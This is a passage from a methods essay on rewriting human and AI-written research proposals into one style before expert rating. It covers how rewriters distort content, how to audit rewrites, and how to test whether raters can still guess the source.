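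Readers of the 2024 study can't make even this comparison, because Si and colleagues describe the rewriter only as "an LLM". They do name the model that generated the ideas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and give its release date. If the rewriter was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model wrote the ideas in one arm and then edited the ideas in both.

A model from a different developer is safer but only partly solves the problem, because language models share many stylistic habits. A human editor would avoid the problem, but would probably recognise many of the sources and would have to edit 98 proposals of about 1,000 words each to cover just two arms of the 2024 study. A human editor makes more sense for a small study, or for a few proposals that the model has damaged.

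Every arm should go through the same rewrite, as in both of these studies. If researchers rewrite only the human texts to match the model texts, or the reverse, only the rewritten arm can lose a caveat or gain a detail, and any such change becomes part of the gap between the arms. The rewriter should also receive one text at a time. If it sees several, it may copy a phrase or a detail from one into another.

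Someone also has to write the style example. Si and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, so it came from neither arm. However, the idea-generating model had this example and the writing instructions when it drafted its proposals. Language models are good at imitating examples, so its drafts may have been close to the target style before rewriting. Hu and colleagues avoid having to choose an author by describing the style instead of giving an example, but GPT-4.1 then has to interpret "clear, neutral, and straightforward".

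Finally, the rewriter has to stay the same for every text. Companies update models without changing their names, so a study should use a dated version where the developer offers one and process all the texts within a short period. If the human ideas arrive in May and the model ideas in August, it is better to wait and rewrite everything in August. Some models don't allow a temperature of 0 (Hu and colleagues note that o3 has no temperature setting), and even at 0 the output can vary slightly, so the study needs to save the output along with the prompt, the settings and the date.

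The prompt should be final before the main run. Hu and colleagues finished revising theirs during the pilots, then applied it to every solution. The pilot should use texts that won't appear in the study, and the team should judge the rewrites by their style and content, never by their scores. A team that revises its prompt after seeing scores can tune it towards the answer it expects. The team must also use the pilot to check that the rewriter produces the intended style. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, for example, various LLM judges could consistently identify the intended style of each rewritten idea.

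### Why one arm may change more than the other

The same instructions change some texts more than others, because a text further from the target style has more sentences to change. Each change could remove a condition or add a detail that the original lacked.

Suppose a human proposal and a model proposal each have 40 sentences, and a rewriter putting both into formal academic prose changes 32 sentences in the human text and 8 in the model text. If one in 20 of those changes also alters the content, the human proposal will average 1.6 content changes and the model proposal 0.4. In this invented example, the rewriter alters the human proposal's content four times as often, even though its error rate per changed sentence is the same for both.

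The kind of error the rewriter makes determines which arm benefits. A rewriter that tends to fill gaps will help the human ideas more than the model ideas, while one that tends to drop details will hurt the human ideas more.

A rewrite can change the model texts more than the human ones. Hu and colleagues' prompt may well have done so, because it targets technical density, branded names and long lists of components. Neither paper reports how much the rewrite changed each arm, so this is an inference. The amount of change is easy to estimate roughly by finding the share of each original's words that survive in the same order, then comparing the averages of the two arms. A large difference would be a reason to check the arm that changed more for harm from the rewrite, but it wouldn't prove that there was any.

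It may help to choose a target style that differs equally from the texts in both arms. Plain, impersonal prose without headings inside the sections would require changes to both a chatty human draft and a model draft full of titled steps. The style example should come from someone who has not seen texts from either arm, and the pilot should confirm that the rewriting changes both kinds of text.

### A worked example

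The following paragraph is an invented example of the kind of draft a researcher might write in a hurry. GSM8K is a public collection of school mathematics problems.

> LLMs mess up long word problems because they lose track of who has what. My idea is to make the model fill in a little table of people and amounts before answering, updating it after every sentence. I tried this on about ten GSM8K questions and it fixed most of them, though it did worse on problems with fractions. Ref. 4 does something similar for stories, not maths. I'd test it on Llama 2 first, then maybe GPT-4 if there's budget left.

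A rewriter with instructions like those of the 2024 study might produce this version, which is also invented:

> Large language models often fail on long word problems because they lose track of how much each person has. The proposed method prompts the model to fill in a table of people and amounts before answering, updating it after every sentence. In preliminary experiments on GSM8K, the method corrected most errors, but performance declined on problems with fractions. Prior work applies a similar approach to stories. The experiments will use LLaMA-3 first and then GPT-4.

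| Original | Rewrite | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "LLMs mess up" | "Large language models often fail on" | Style |
| "who has what" | "how much each person has" | Style |
| "My idea: … make the model fill in a little table" | "The proposed method prompts the model … to fill in a table" | Style |
| "about ten GSM8K questions and it fixed most of them" | "preliminary experiments on GSM8K … corrected most errors" | Content: the size of the trial is gone |
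| "it got worse when the problem had fractions" | "performance declined on problems with fractions" | Style: the caveat survives |
| "Ref. 4" | "Prior work" | Content, ordered by the prompt |
| "not maths" | Deleted | Content: the author's claim to novelty is gone |
| "I'd test it on" | "The experiments will use" | Style |
| "Llama 2" | "LLaMA-3" | Content, ordered by the prompt |
| "maybe GPT-4 if there's budget left" | "and then GPT-4" | Content: a possibility has become a commitment |

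Five of the ten changes affect content, and the prompt required only two of those. The rewrite reads well, so a reviewer who saw only the rewrite would have no reason to suspect it. "Preliminary experiments" sounds like more evidence than about ten questions, so the reviewer may rate expected effectiveness higher. Without "not maths", the reviewer may assume that the earlier paper already covered this case and lower the novelty score. The missing budget condition could raise or lower the feasibility score.

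None of the three changes that the instructions didn't ask for was needed for a formal tone. "In an informal trial on about ten GSM8K questions" and "GPT-4 if the budget allows" are both good academic prose.

Suppose a language model had proposed the same idea: "The proposed method, State-Table Prompting, instructs the model to build a table of people and amounts and to update it after each sentence. We will evaluate it on LLaMA-2 and GPT-4." The rewriter would update one version number, would keep the method's invented name, and might change nothing else. The model's paragraph contains no small trial to exaggerate and no budget condition to omit.

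Rules against these changes can go in a separate part of the prompt, so that a team can revise the style instructions without touching the protections. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which rewrites research papers to test LLM reviewers, does something like this by using one set of "content integrity rules" in several rewriting prompts. For research ideas, such a set might include:

- Keep every number, including the size of any trial, and words such as "about".
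- Keep every condition attached to a plan and every statement about what earlier work has not done.
- Copy the names and versions of existing models, datasets and methods exactly.
- Replace a numbered reference with the author and year from the author's list. If there is no list, write "reference not supplied".
- Leave vague passages as vague as they are.
- Keep any word that limits a claim.

The last rule is the hardest to reconcile with a uniform tone. *Style over Substance?* includes a sample sentence about why the effects of writing style are hard to study. One version says they are hard to study "because" papers that differ in style also differ in content. The version written to sound less confident says "in part because", which implies that there are other reasons. That change in confidence was deliberate, but a rewriter told to sound neutral could easily delete "in part" and make the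 claim stronger than the author intended.

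## Checking that the content survived

Rules in the prompt make damage to the content less likely, but someone still has to do a content audit, reading each rewrite beside its original, to confirm that the content is intact.

### Kinds of damage

The examples below come from one imaginary proposal to ask a language model the same question several times in order to detect when it is guessing.

| Damage | Original | Rewrite | What a reviewer may conclude |
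|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "For questions with one right answer, we compare five replies" | "We compare five replies" | The method also covers open questions |
| Hedge turned into a claim | "Disagreement may be a sign of guessing" | "Disagreement is a sign of guessing" | The author has evidence for this |
| Vague step made to sound specific | "We combine the scores" | "We compute a weighted average of the scores" | The author has worked out the method |
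| Gap silently filled | No baseline named | "We compare the method with a single reply" | The experiment plan is complete |
| Technical term replaced by a near-synonym | "We measure calibration" | "We measure accuracy" | The project repeats a standard test |
| Lost citation | "We take a majority vote, as in the self-consistency paper" | "We take a majority vote" | The voting step is the author's own |

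Replacing "calibration" with "accuracy" changes the meaning. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure, and a model can be accurate without being calibrated. An editor outside the field might miss the change because "accuracy" looks like a simpler word for the same thing.

Some of these changes help the author and others do harm. The weighted average and the added baseline are improvements that the author didn't make. The dropped condition could help or harm, because it makes the method look broader and more exciting, but a reviewer may notice that replies to open questions never match exactly. An audit therefore has to describe the changes as well as count them. It should also keep a separate count of changes the prompt required, such as deleted reference numbers.

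### What models do to scientific claims

The largest study of lost qualifications, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion: turning a result about particular patients into a statement about a whole group, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

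In one example, the original abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 replaced this with the claim that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The new version omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and the word "safe" goes well beyond the original conclusion.

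Peters and Chin-Yee had language models summarize 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked for a summary, 65 of its summaries contained one, as did 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. The three Claude models stayed closest to the originals. None differed significantly from the abstracts, although the difference was nearly significant for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 40 summaries with broad conclusions.

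Asking for accuracy mostly made the results worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind, but they didn't test this. The result is another reason to list in the prompt exactly what must stay. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

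Summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research for doctors, did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the full articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

These figures probably overstate the risk for style normalisation, because a full rewrite can keep every clause that a summary would have to cut. Proposals mostly describe future work, so the change of tense matters less, and the models are now at least a generation old. But the results are relevant to any study that reduces ideas to short summaries before rating them.

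Models also strengthen claims when they aren't asked to shorten the text. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, reports a small preliminary test in which two models rewrote carefully hedged paragraphs to be "more polished and compelling". Rules that tied the models to the evidence stopped them from adding superlatives, but 60 to 63% of the revisions still drifted from the evidence. One model removed hedges in 29 places and the other in 11. The paragraphs were synthetic, and a request for compelling prose invites exaggeration, unlike a request for neutral prose.

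A model asked only to correct grammar can still change an argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. One student argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason and makes the sentence contradict itself. The models also had an expert's comments on each draft, which may have prompted some of the changes. But the students had the same kind of comments, and their revisions changed the essays much less.

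The study closest to research writing is *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* by Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026). They had a model rewrite single claims from scientific papers and told it to preserve the meaning. Four of the researchers then judged 282 of the rewrites and found 81.8% consistent with the original. The figure was lowest, at 74.5%, when the prompt asked for text that would impress reviewers. It was only 90% even when the model just inserted one decorative word, such as "noteworthy".

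Some of these rewrites weakened the claims. When asked for a cautious tone, the model changed "30%" to "roughly 30%", which makes an exact result harder to prove wrong. A rewriter told to use a formal, careful style could do the same to every number in a proposal.

None of the 282 claims came from the prompts for grammar, fluency or academic style, which are the closest to style normalisation, so the evidence on those prompts is indirect. When Wu and colleagues asked eleven models whether a table or figure supported each claim, these three kinds of polishing hardly changed the models' confidence, while the cautious rewrites consistently raised it. Stable confidence doesn't prove that the meaning stayed the same, but it suggests that a prompt does less damage if it leaves the strength of claims alone.

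### Does it help to ask the model to keep the author's voice?

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested this on 300 personal narratives averaging 244 words, drawn from oral histories, written recollections and social media posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every narrative under three prompts. One asked for an improved story with the same meaning, one only for a rewrite, and one for an improved story that kept the author's voice and emotional tone. That gave 2,700 rewrites, which van Nuenen compared with the originals on 13 linguistic markers, such as word length, contractions, commas and first-person pronouns.

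When asked to improve a text, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. Words became longer and vocabulary more varied, while contractions and "I" became rarer. The average change was large (Cohen's d = 1.11), and leaving out the word "improve" made no real difference (1.16). Asking them to keep the author's voice reduced the change to 0.76, but 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction.

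This is partly good news for anyone designing a style normaliser, because it shows that models reliably move different writers' texts towards one style. But connectives such as "because" and "therefore" also became less common and abstract nouns more common, and asking the model to keep the author's voice did not stop the loss of connectives. A missing "because" may only change the tone of a story, but in a proposal it can remove the reason for expecting a method to work.

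van Nuenen concludes from automatic similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90 that the rewrites mainly changed form and kept the content. One of his own examples suggests that this is too generous. A health insurance executive explained that "what we primarily do here" is sell insurance, and went on to describe his own job of setting prices. In Gemini's version, providing health insurance is "my primary focus", so the company's business has become the speaker's. The rewrite also has him forecasting costs "accurately", which he never claimed.

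Rewriting should change a research proposal less than a personal narrative, because the proposal starts closer to formal prose. Among the narratives, contractions fell most in the oral histories and hardly at all in the written recollections, which were already fairly formal.

### Why similarity scores can't replace reading

Researchers often check a rewrite by computing how similar its embedding is to the original's. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The check takes little compute and can be run on every text, but it misses the changes that matter most here.

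The similarity measure used in *Style over Substance?* barely changed when hedging increased ninefold, so it will not detect one missing "may". The study had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers to sound less confident, which raised the number of hedges from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words. These rewrites still scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. Versions written to sound more confident, with 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words, scored 0.999. The rewrites were meant to change only the tone, so high scores were the hoped-for result.

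A second automatic measure, AlignScore, estimates whether one text supports the statements in another. The less confident versions scored 0.895 and the other three kinds of rewrite scored between 0.963 and 0.982, so AlignScore did detect the difference. The score could help an auditor decide which proposals to read first, but a low score doesn't show whether the rewrite reversed one conclusion or made many harmless changes.

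A large movement in embeddings can also overstate how much the meaning changed, because vocabulary and tone affect embeddings too. Abdulhai and colleagues treat such movements as evidence that models changed the meaning of the essays. Their example of the reversed argument is better evidence, because a reader can see what went wrong.

### The manual check in the 2024 study

In the study by Si and colleagues, the first author compared each of the 49 human proposals with its rewritten version to make sure all the original content was still there.

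This check covered every human text, so no damaged proposal could be missed because of sampling. The checker worked in the field and could recognise a misused technical term. The check also protected the human ideas, which readers would most suspect a model of distorting.

The check was limited because only one person did it, and he knew where the texts came from because he was checking only human proposals. Si and colleagues do not say how many problems he found or corrected. They describe a check for lost content but do not make clear whether he also looked for additions. They report no similar check of the model proposals.

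The paper also discloses that two of its three authors expected no difference between human and model ideas, while the first author expected the model ideas to do better. Nothing suggests that he was careless, but someone who expects the human ideas to be weaker may not notice that a rewrite has made one weaker.

The missing check of the model proposals matters more if the rewriter improved them than if it damaged them. If it damaged them, their true advantage in novelty was larger than the study reported. If it filled gaps or sharpened vague steps, part of the reported advantage came from the rewriter. Only a comparison with the originals could show which happened, and how often.

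### An audit procedure

A stronger audit treats both arms alike and produces numbers that a reader can check.

1. **List the statements in the original.** Someone who hasn't seen the rewrite breaks the text into the smallest pieces that could be right or wrong separately. "We will test 200 questions on GPT-4 if the budget allows" contains three: the number, the model and the condition. The list should include reasons, citations and limitations. It should also note obvious gaps, such as "does not say how to combine the scores".
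2. **Mark each statement.** Two people who know the field, and whom nobody has told the source, work separately. They mark each statement as kept, altered or lost.
3. **Read in the other direction.** The same two people go through the rewrite and mark as added anything that they can't trace to the original. Without this step, they will miss most filled gaps, because a list made from the original has no entry for something that was never there.
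4. **Settle disagreements and repair the text.** A third person decides the disputed cases. An editor then restores the original meaning in the study's style, and one of the auditors checks the new sentence.
5. **Ask the author, where possible.** The author reads the repaired version and reports anything that misrepresents the idea.
6. **Report the results for each arm.** The report gives the number of statements checked and the number altered, lost and added, both before and after repairs.

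The auditors will often guess the source of a text because they have to read the original prose. Presenting texts from all arms in random order, with the same instructions for each, at least stops them from deliberately applying different standards. The auditors shouldn't rate the ideas afterwards.

Judges will also disagree about whether a rewrite kept the meaning. The four in the study by Wu and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.25. This is partly because kappa counts only agreement beyond chance, and two people who each call 82% of rewrites consistent will agree about 70% of the time by chance. Another statistic, less sensitive to such lopsided answers, was 0.71. Wu and colleagues conclude that the judges agreed that changes were uncommon but not on which claims had changed. Written rules for common cases, such as whether "roughly 30%" counts as altered, should help.

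Disagreement between the two auditors gives a rough estimate of how many changes both missed. Suppose one finds 8 changes and the other finds 6, with 4 on both lists. The second auditor caught half of the first one's 8, so she probably caught about half of all the changes, which suggests a total of 12. Together they found 10, so they missed about 2. The number missed is probably higher, because both auditors tend to miss the same subtle changes.

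Asking authors to approve the rewritten texts catches errors that nobody else can see, such as a near-synonym that changes the meaning but still makes sense. It also creates an imbalance, because a language model can't approve its text in the same way a human author can. Authors may also be tempted to improve the idea. It is probably fairest to let them point out errors but not rewrite anything, and to accept a correction only if the original text supports it.

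The report should also count errors in each direction separately, because opposite errors cancel out in a total. When Peters and Chin-Yee tested Claude 2 on 200 abstracts, it broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13. These 23 changes mostly offset each other, so the number of texts with broad conclusions fell only from 108 in the originals to 105 in the summaries.

### How many errors to expect

Small error rates add up over a whole proposal. If the rewriter alters 1% of statements, each independently of the others, a proposal with 20 statements has a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of surviving unchanged. About 18% of proposals would then contain at least one altered statement, or about 9 of the 49 proposals in an arm the size of those in the 2024 study.

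Twenty statements is a modest number for a 900-word proposal. The table shows how the result depends on the error rate and the level of detail.

| Statements altered | Proposals affected, 20 statements each | Proposals affected, 60 statements each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 of 49 | 3 of 49 |
| 1% | 9 of 49 | 22 of 49 |
| 5% | 31 of 49 | 47 of 49 |

Nobody has measured the error rate for research proposals, and 1% may be too low. Wu and colleagues' judges found that the meaning had changed in about 18% of claims, though the prompts mostly asked for a different tone. Errors may also cluster, for example when the rewriter misunderstands one proposal completely. The same number of errors would then affect fewer proposals but harm each one more.

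Checking only a sample of proposals saves time, but finding no errors in it doesn't rule out a low rate of damage. If the rewriter damaged 10% of proposals, auditors who checked 30 would still find no errors about 4% of the time. At a 5% rate, they would find none about 21% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, 30 proposals without errors rule out only damage rates above about 10%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of proposals checked, so lowering it to 2% would take about 150 proposals without errors.

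That limit describes the rewriter's error rate over many texts. If the 30 come from a fixed arm of 49, the 19 unread proposals could still include 3 damaged ones by the same standard. With so few texts, checking them all makes more sense, as Si and colleagues did for the human arm. At half an hour per proposal, each auditor would need 49 hours to check two arms of 49. That is a lot of work, but the 298 reviews in the 2024 study took about 32 minutes each, or roughly 160 hours in total.

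Error rates for each arm also show whether distortion could explain a result. If bad rewrites lowered the novelty scores of 9 of the 49 human proposals by one point each, the human average would fall by 0.18 points. The gap in the 2024 study was 0.80 points, so each of the nine would have to lose more than four points to explain the whole gap. At an error rate of 5%, which affects 31 of the 49 proposals, a loss of about 1.3 points each would be enough to explain it.

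## Testing whether raters can still tell who wrote the text

If raters' source guesses are no better than chance after a rewrite, their beliefs about the source can't favour one arm by much.

The 50% accuracy that Si and colleagues report for their rewritten proposals is hard to interpret, because they describe the test only as small-scale. The main text doesn't give the number of judgments, judges or proposals, or break the result down by arm. It also doesn't give an accuracy for the original proposals, so readers can't tell how much the rewrite contributed. If the experts were right only 55% of the time on the originals, the rewrite lowered their accuracy by just five percentage points.

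### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose the experts made 20 judgments and got 10 right. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit this result, runs from 27% to 73%. Experts who can identify nearly three texts in four could therefore score 50%. If they got 50 of 100 right, the interval would run from 40% to 60%.

A team can calculate in advance how many judgments it needs. The table assumes the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, so four out of five such tests would detect the accuracy shown.

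| True accuracy | Judgments needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 783 |
| 60% | About 194 |
| 70% | About 47 |

These numbers assume that judgments are independent, which they rarely are in practice. Raters who read the same proposal tend to be right or wrong together because they see the same giveaway phrase. Suppose five raters each judge the same 20 proposals, and the correlation between their answers on one proposal is 0.2. The 100 judgments then carry about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the interval around 50% widens to about 37% to 63%. Adding proposals narrows the interval more than adding raters for the same proposals.

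How much accuracy a study can tolerate depends on what the belief does to the scores:

*gap caused by belief = (share of model texts judged to be AI − share of human texts judged to be AI) × effect of that belief on the score*

If raters identify the source correctly 60% of the time in both arms, they attribute 60% of the model texts and 40% of the human texts to a model, a difference of 20 percentage points. If believing that a model wrote a text added one point to its novelty score, the gap between the arms would widen by 0.2 points. The belief would have to add four points to explain all of the 0.80-point gap in the 2024 study. Failing to detect a true accuracy of 60% would therefore matter much less in that study than failing to detect one of 90%.

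### Guesses that allow "cannot tell"

Forcing every rater to choose turns honest uncertainty into noise. If the form offers "cannot tell" as a third answer, simple accuracy no longer works well, because the result depends on how the team counts the unsure answers. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers ask patients whether they received the drug or the placebo. A common solution there is Bang's blinding index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang:

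*index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including unsure ones*

If raters give 25 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 10 unsure ones for the model texts, the index is (25 − 15) / 50 = 0.20. It runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right, and random guessing gives a value near 0. With only 50 answers, the 95% interval around 0.20 is about −0.04 to 0.44, so the result could be due to chance.

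Dropping the unsure answers would give 25 right out of 40, or 62.5%. A group with 5 right, 3 wrong and 42 unsure would also score 62.5%, although hardly anyone in it claimed to know and its index is only 0.04.

Researchers calculate the index separately for each arm, which reveals raters who lean towards one answer. A rater who calls everything AI-generated scores 1 on the model texts and −1 on the human texts, and can't tell them apart. In a set with equal numbers of both, her overall accuracy would be 50%, which could hide this pattern.

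### One-page physics proposals

The physics and cosmology study by Liu and colleagues shows how much reviewers can detect when texts share a layout but have not been rewritten into a uniform style. For each of eight projects, an expert supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A researcher who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan. Students from outside the specialty used a fixed prompt to get three more plans from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and accepted the first output. All four plans therefore had the same basic idea and differed only in the planning and writing.

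The four human reviewers were all authors of the paper. They and the two model judges scored each plan from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. The table shows the average over these four aspects.

| Writer of the plan | Human reviewers who identified the source | Score from human reviewers | Score from Claude Opus 4.8 | Score from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72% | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
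| ChatGPT | 84% | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 72% | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 81% | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

The human reviewers were right in about 77% of their 128 judgments. That sounds impressive until one notices that 24 of the 32 plans came from models, so a reviewer who always answered "AI" would have scored 75%. The figures for each arm are more informative. The 79% for model plans and 72% for human plans correspond to Bang indices of 0.58 and 0.44, so the reviewers really could tell the two apart. (The paper's abstract gives 100% accuracy for human reviewers, which doesn't match its results section.)

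The human figure is imprecise because it rests on 32 judgments of eight plans. Even if those judgments were independent, the interval would run from about 53% to 86%. At least one clearly wasn't. The reviewer chose "AI" because they had "already selected two humans". Reviewers can form theories about the mix even when, as here, nobody has told them how many plans came from each source.

Liu and colleagues don't report scores by guessed source, which would show whether reviewers marked a plan down when they believed a model had written it. There is no sign of this in the average scores, since ChatGPT's plans were the easiest to identify and scored lowest, but DeepSeek's were nearly as easy to identify and scored highest. Human and model plans had equal averages overall, but there were large differences between projects. Reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight, and one weak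 human plan averaged 2.4.

The human reviewers guessed each plan's source before scoring it. This order is risky because a reviewer who has just written "AI" may score the plan with that in mind. Liu and colleagues tested the reverse order only with a language model. It scored all the plans first and still gave the model-written plans 4.51 and the human-written plans 3.50, so being asked about the source evidently didn't cause its preference. Human raters might behave differently, but a study can avoid this risk by collecting all the scores before asking about the source.

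### Papers and proposals in IdeaTaste

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues divided 192 proposals and papers from four areas of computer science into six blocks of 32 for expert review. Each document received two reviews, 384 in all. For each document, reviewers chose between "real paper", "AI-generated" and "unclear".

Zhong and colleagues put the documents into a common format but don't describe rewriting them. Reviewers saw a title, an abstract and a summary with five fields: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model extracted the summary from the abstract and was instructed to leave out results and any name coined in the document for its own work. But the abstract appeared beside the summary, so reviewers could still see the original prose, the names and any results. Results alone could identify many of the papers, since a proposal has none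 to report. Reviewers might also have seen some of the papers before.

The paper gives the share of reviews that called the text AI-generated (86% for proposals and 39% for papers) but not how the other answers divide between "real paper" and "unclear", so we can't calculate an exact accuracy or Bang index. We can calculate the range the index must fall in. For the proposals, it lies between 0.73 and 0.86. For the papers, it lies between −0.39, if all the remaining answers were "unclear", and 0.22, if none were. So reviewers were good at recognising proposals and at best mediocre at recognising papers.

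Part of the explanation is that the raters chose "AI-generated" in 63% of all reviews, although only half the documents were. Some of the guesses counted as wrong may also have been right about who wrote the prose. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers wrote some of the 2026 papers with help from models, so the label "human" describes who chose and released the work better than who wrote each sentence. A cleaner test would require asking the human writers whether they used a model, or telling them not to.

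The papers scored higher than the average proposal on every measure, but the proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were a partial exception.

| Score (0 to 100) | 2026 papers | All model proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
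| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |
| Reviews judging the text AI-generated | 39% | 86% | 88% |

Reviewers flagged DeepSeek's proposals as model-written as often as the rest, but still scored them above the papers on presentation, soundness and contribution. Suspecting that a model wrote a proposal evidently didn't rule out a good score, though it might have lowered the scores somewhat. Only 16 of the proposals came from DeepSeek.

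Zhong and colleagues don't report scores by guessed source for the full sample either. They print one reviewer's guess and scores for each of five documents. The two that reviewers took for AI-generated have overall ratings of 25 and 50, while the one taken for a human paper and the two marked unsure all have 75. One of the two low-rated documents was a human paper. This could mean that reviewers gave lower ratings because they suspected AI authorship, or that they suspected AI authorship because the ideas were weak. But Zhong and colleagues picked these five to illustrate other points, so we can't infer much from them about the other 187.

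### Cues that remained in the 2024 study

The human and model proposals in the 2024 study differed in ways that rewriting the wording and format would probably not remove. Length is the easiest difference to measure. Human ideas averaged 902 words and model ideas averaged 1,186. Si and colleagues don't say whether they counted the words before or after the rewrite, but they report the averages alongside the hours that writers spent on their ideas, which suggests that they counted the submitted versions. The difference probably survived the rewrite anyway, because the rewriter had instructions to keep all the content.

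Lengths varied within each arm by a standard deviation of about 240 words, so the 285-word gap between the arms is large. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a rater who attributed every proposal over 1,044 words to the model would be right about 72% of the time by length alone. Yet the experts in the source-guess test were right only 10 times out of 20. Perhaps they ignored length, or the rewrite evened it out after all. The test may also have been too small to show the effect, since that result is just compatible with a true accuracy of 72%.

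Raters can't easily use length to guess a text's source until they know what lengths are typical. Reviewers in the main study wrote an average of 3.8 reviews each, so they had little chance to learn that the longer proposals tend to come from one source. Reviewers who read 32 documents, as in the physics study and *IdeaTaste*, have a much better chance. A source-guess test should therefore show each rater at least as many texts as she will see in the study. To narrow the gap in length, it is better to give all writers a word range at the start than to have the rewriter cut or pad their texts.

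Invented method names are more conspicuous. Si and colleagues print four randomly chosen pairs of ideas, each with one human and one model idea on the same topic. In every pair, one title consists of an abstract coined name, a colon and a phrase beginning with an "-ing" verb. The four names are "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", "Semantic Divergence Minimization" and "Temporal Dependency Unfolding". The other titles are plainer, such as "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers". Anyone who notices this pattern can sort all four pairs by title alone, presumably correctly. The rewriting prompt protected these names from changes.

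An expert could also guess the source from the research plan itself. Reviewers noticed that some model ideas were vague about implementation, used a dataset for a task it doesn't fit, or required training a model with 176 billion parameters. Human ideas more often built on familiar problems and existing techniques. A rewriter that removed these patterns would be improving or damaging the idea.

### Signs of the author's native language

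Many researchers write in English as a second language, and their phrasing can reveal their first. In a comparison of human and model ideas, this would mark some of the human texts. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested how much of this signal a model rewrite removes. ("L1" means first language.)

They trained two language models to classify abstracts of scientific papers into eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The test set contained 1,200 abstracts of computational linguistics papers, split equally among the groups and among three periods, the earliest ending in 2015 and the latest from 2023 to 2025. Three models then rewrote the abstracts, using prompts for anything from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. No model classified abstracts it had rewritten.

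Before rewriting, the classifiers assigned 62% to 73% of the abstracts to the right group, depending on the period and the classifier. After rewriting, they assigned 36% to 57% correctly. Random guessing would get 12.5% right, so rewriting removed some of the clues to an abstract's group but left many of them.

The effect varied by language. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, one classifier recognised only 11% of the British English ones, down from 56%, and it labelled many texts from other groups as American English. It still recognised 53% of the Chinese abstracts, down from 92%, and about 92% of the abstracts it labelled Chinese were correctly labelled, up from 84%. The rewrite apparently disguised the less distinctive Chinese abstracts but left the most distinctive ones easy to recognise. Some authors may therefore remain identifiable even when the average recognition rate is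 low.

Utami and Sasano averaged the results over the three prompts, so these figures don't show how much more a full rewrite hides than proofreading does. They also inferred each author's native language from names and affiliations, and those inferences will sometimes be wrong. Some of the remaining signal may come from subject matter, because an abstract about Japanese grammar is more likely to have Japanese authors, whatever the wording. The judges were classifiers trained on 1,600 labelled abstracts. Human raters would probably notice much less, but researchers who use LLM judges should expect them to pick up cues that people miss.

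### Why chance-level guessing isn't enough

Raters may guess the source correctly only 50% of the time even when the writing affects their scores. Suppose the rewritten model proposals still read a little more smoothly than the human ones. One rater thinks smooth writing comes from a language model, while another thinks it comes from an experienced researcher. The first will tend to guess right and the second wrong, so their combined accuracy may be 50%. If both also give smooth writing an extra half point, the model arm gains half a point. The source-guess test would miss this because it measures what raters believe about the author, not how the writing affects their scores.

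By contrast, the human reviewers in the physics study usually recognised the source but gave both arms the same average score.

### When a correct guess rests on content

Raters may identify authors more often than chance even when the rewrite has worked, because the content can also give clues. Some of the cues in the physics study were stylistic, such as prose that looked "too clean" or the use of "we". Others came from the content of the plan. The judges associated human authors with specific laser settings, or with testing a method on simulated data before using real data. They associated models with irrelevant tools and unrealistic timelines. A good rewrite would keep these content cues, and good reviewers should take them into account.

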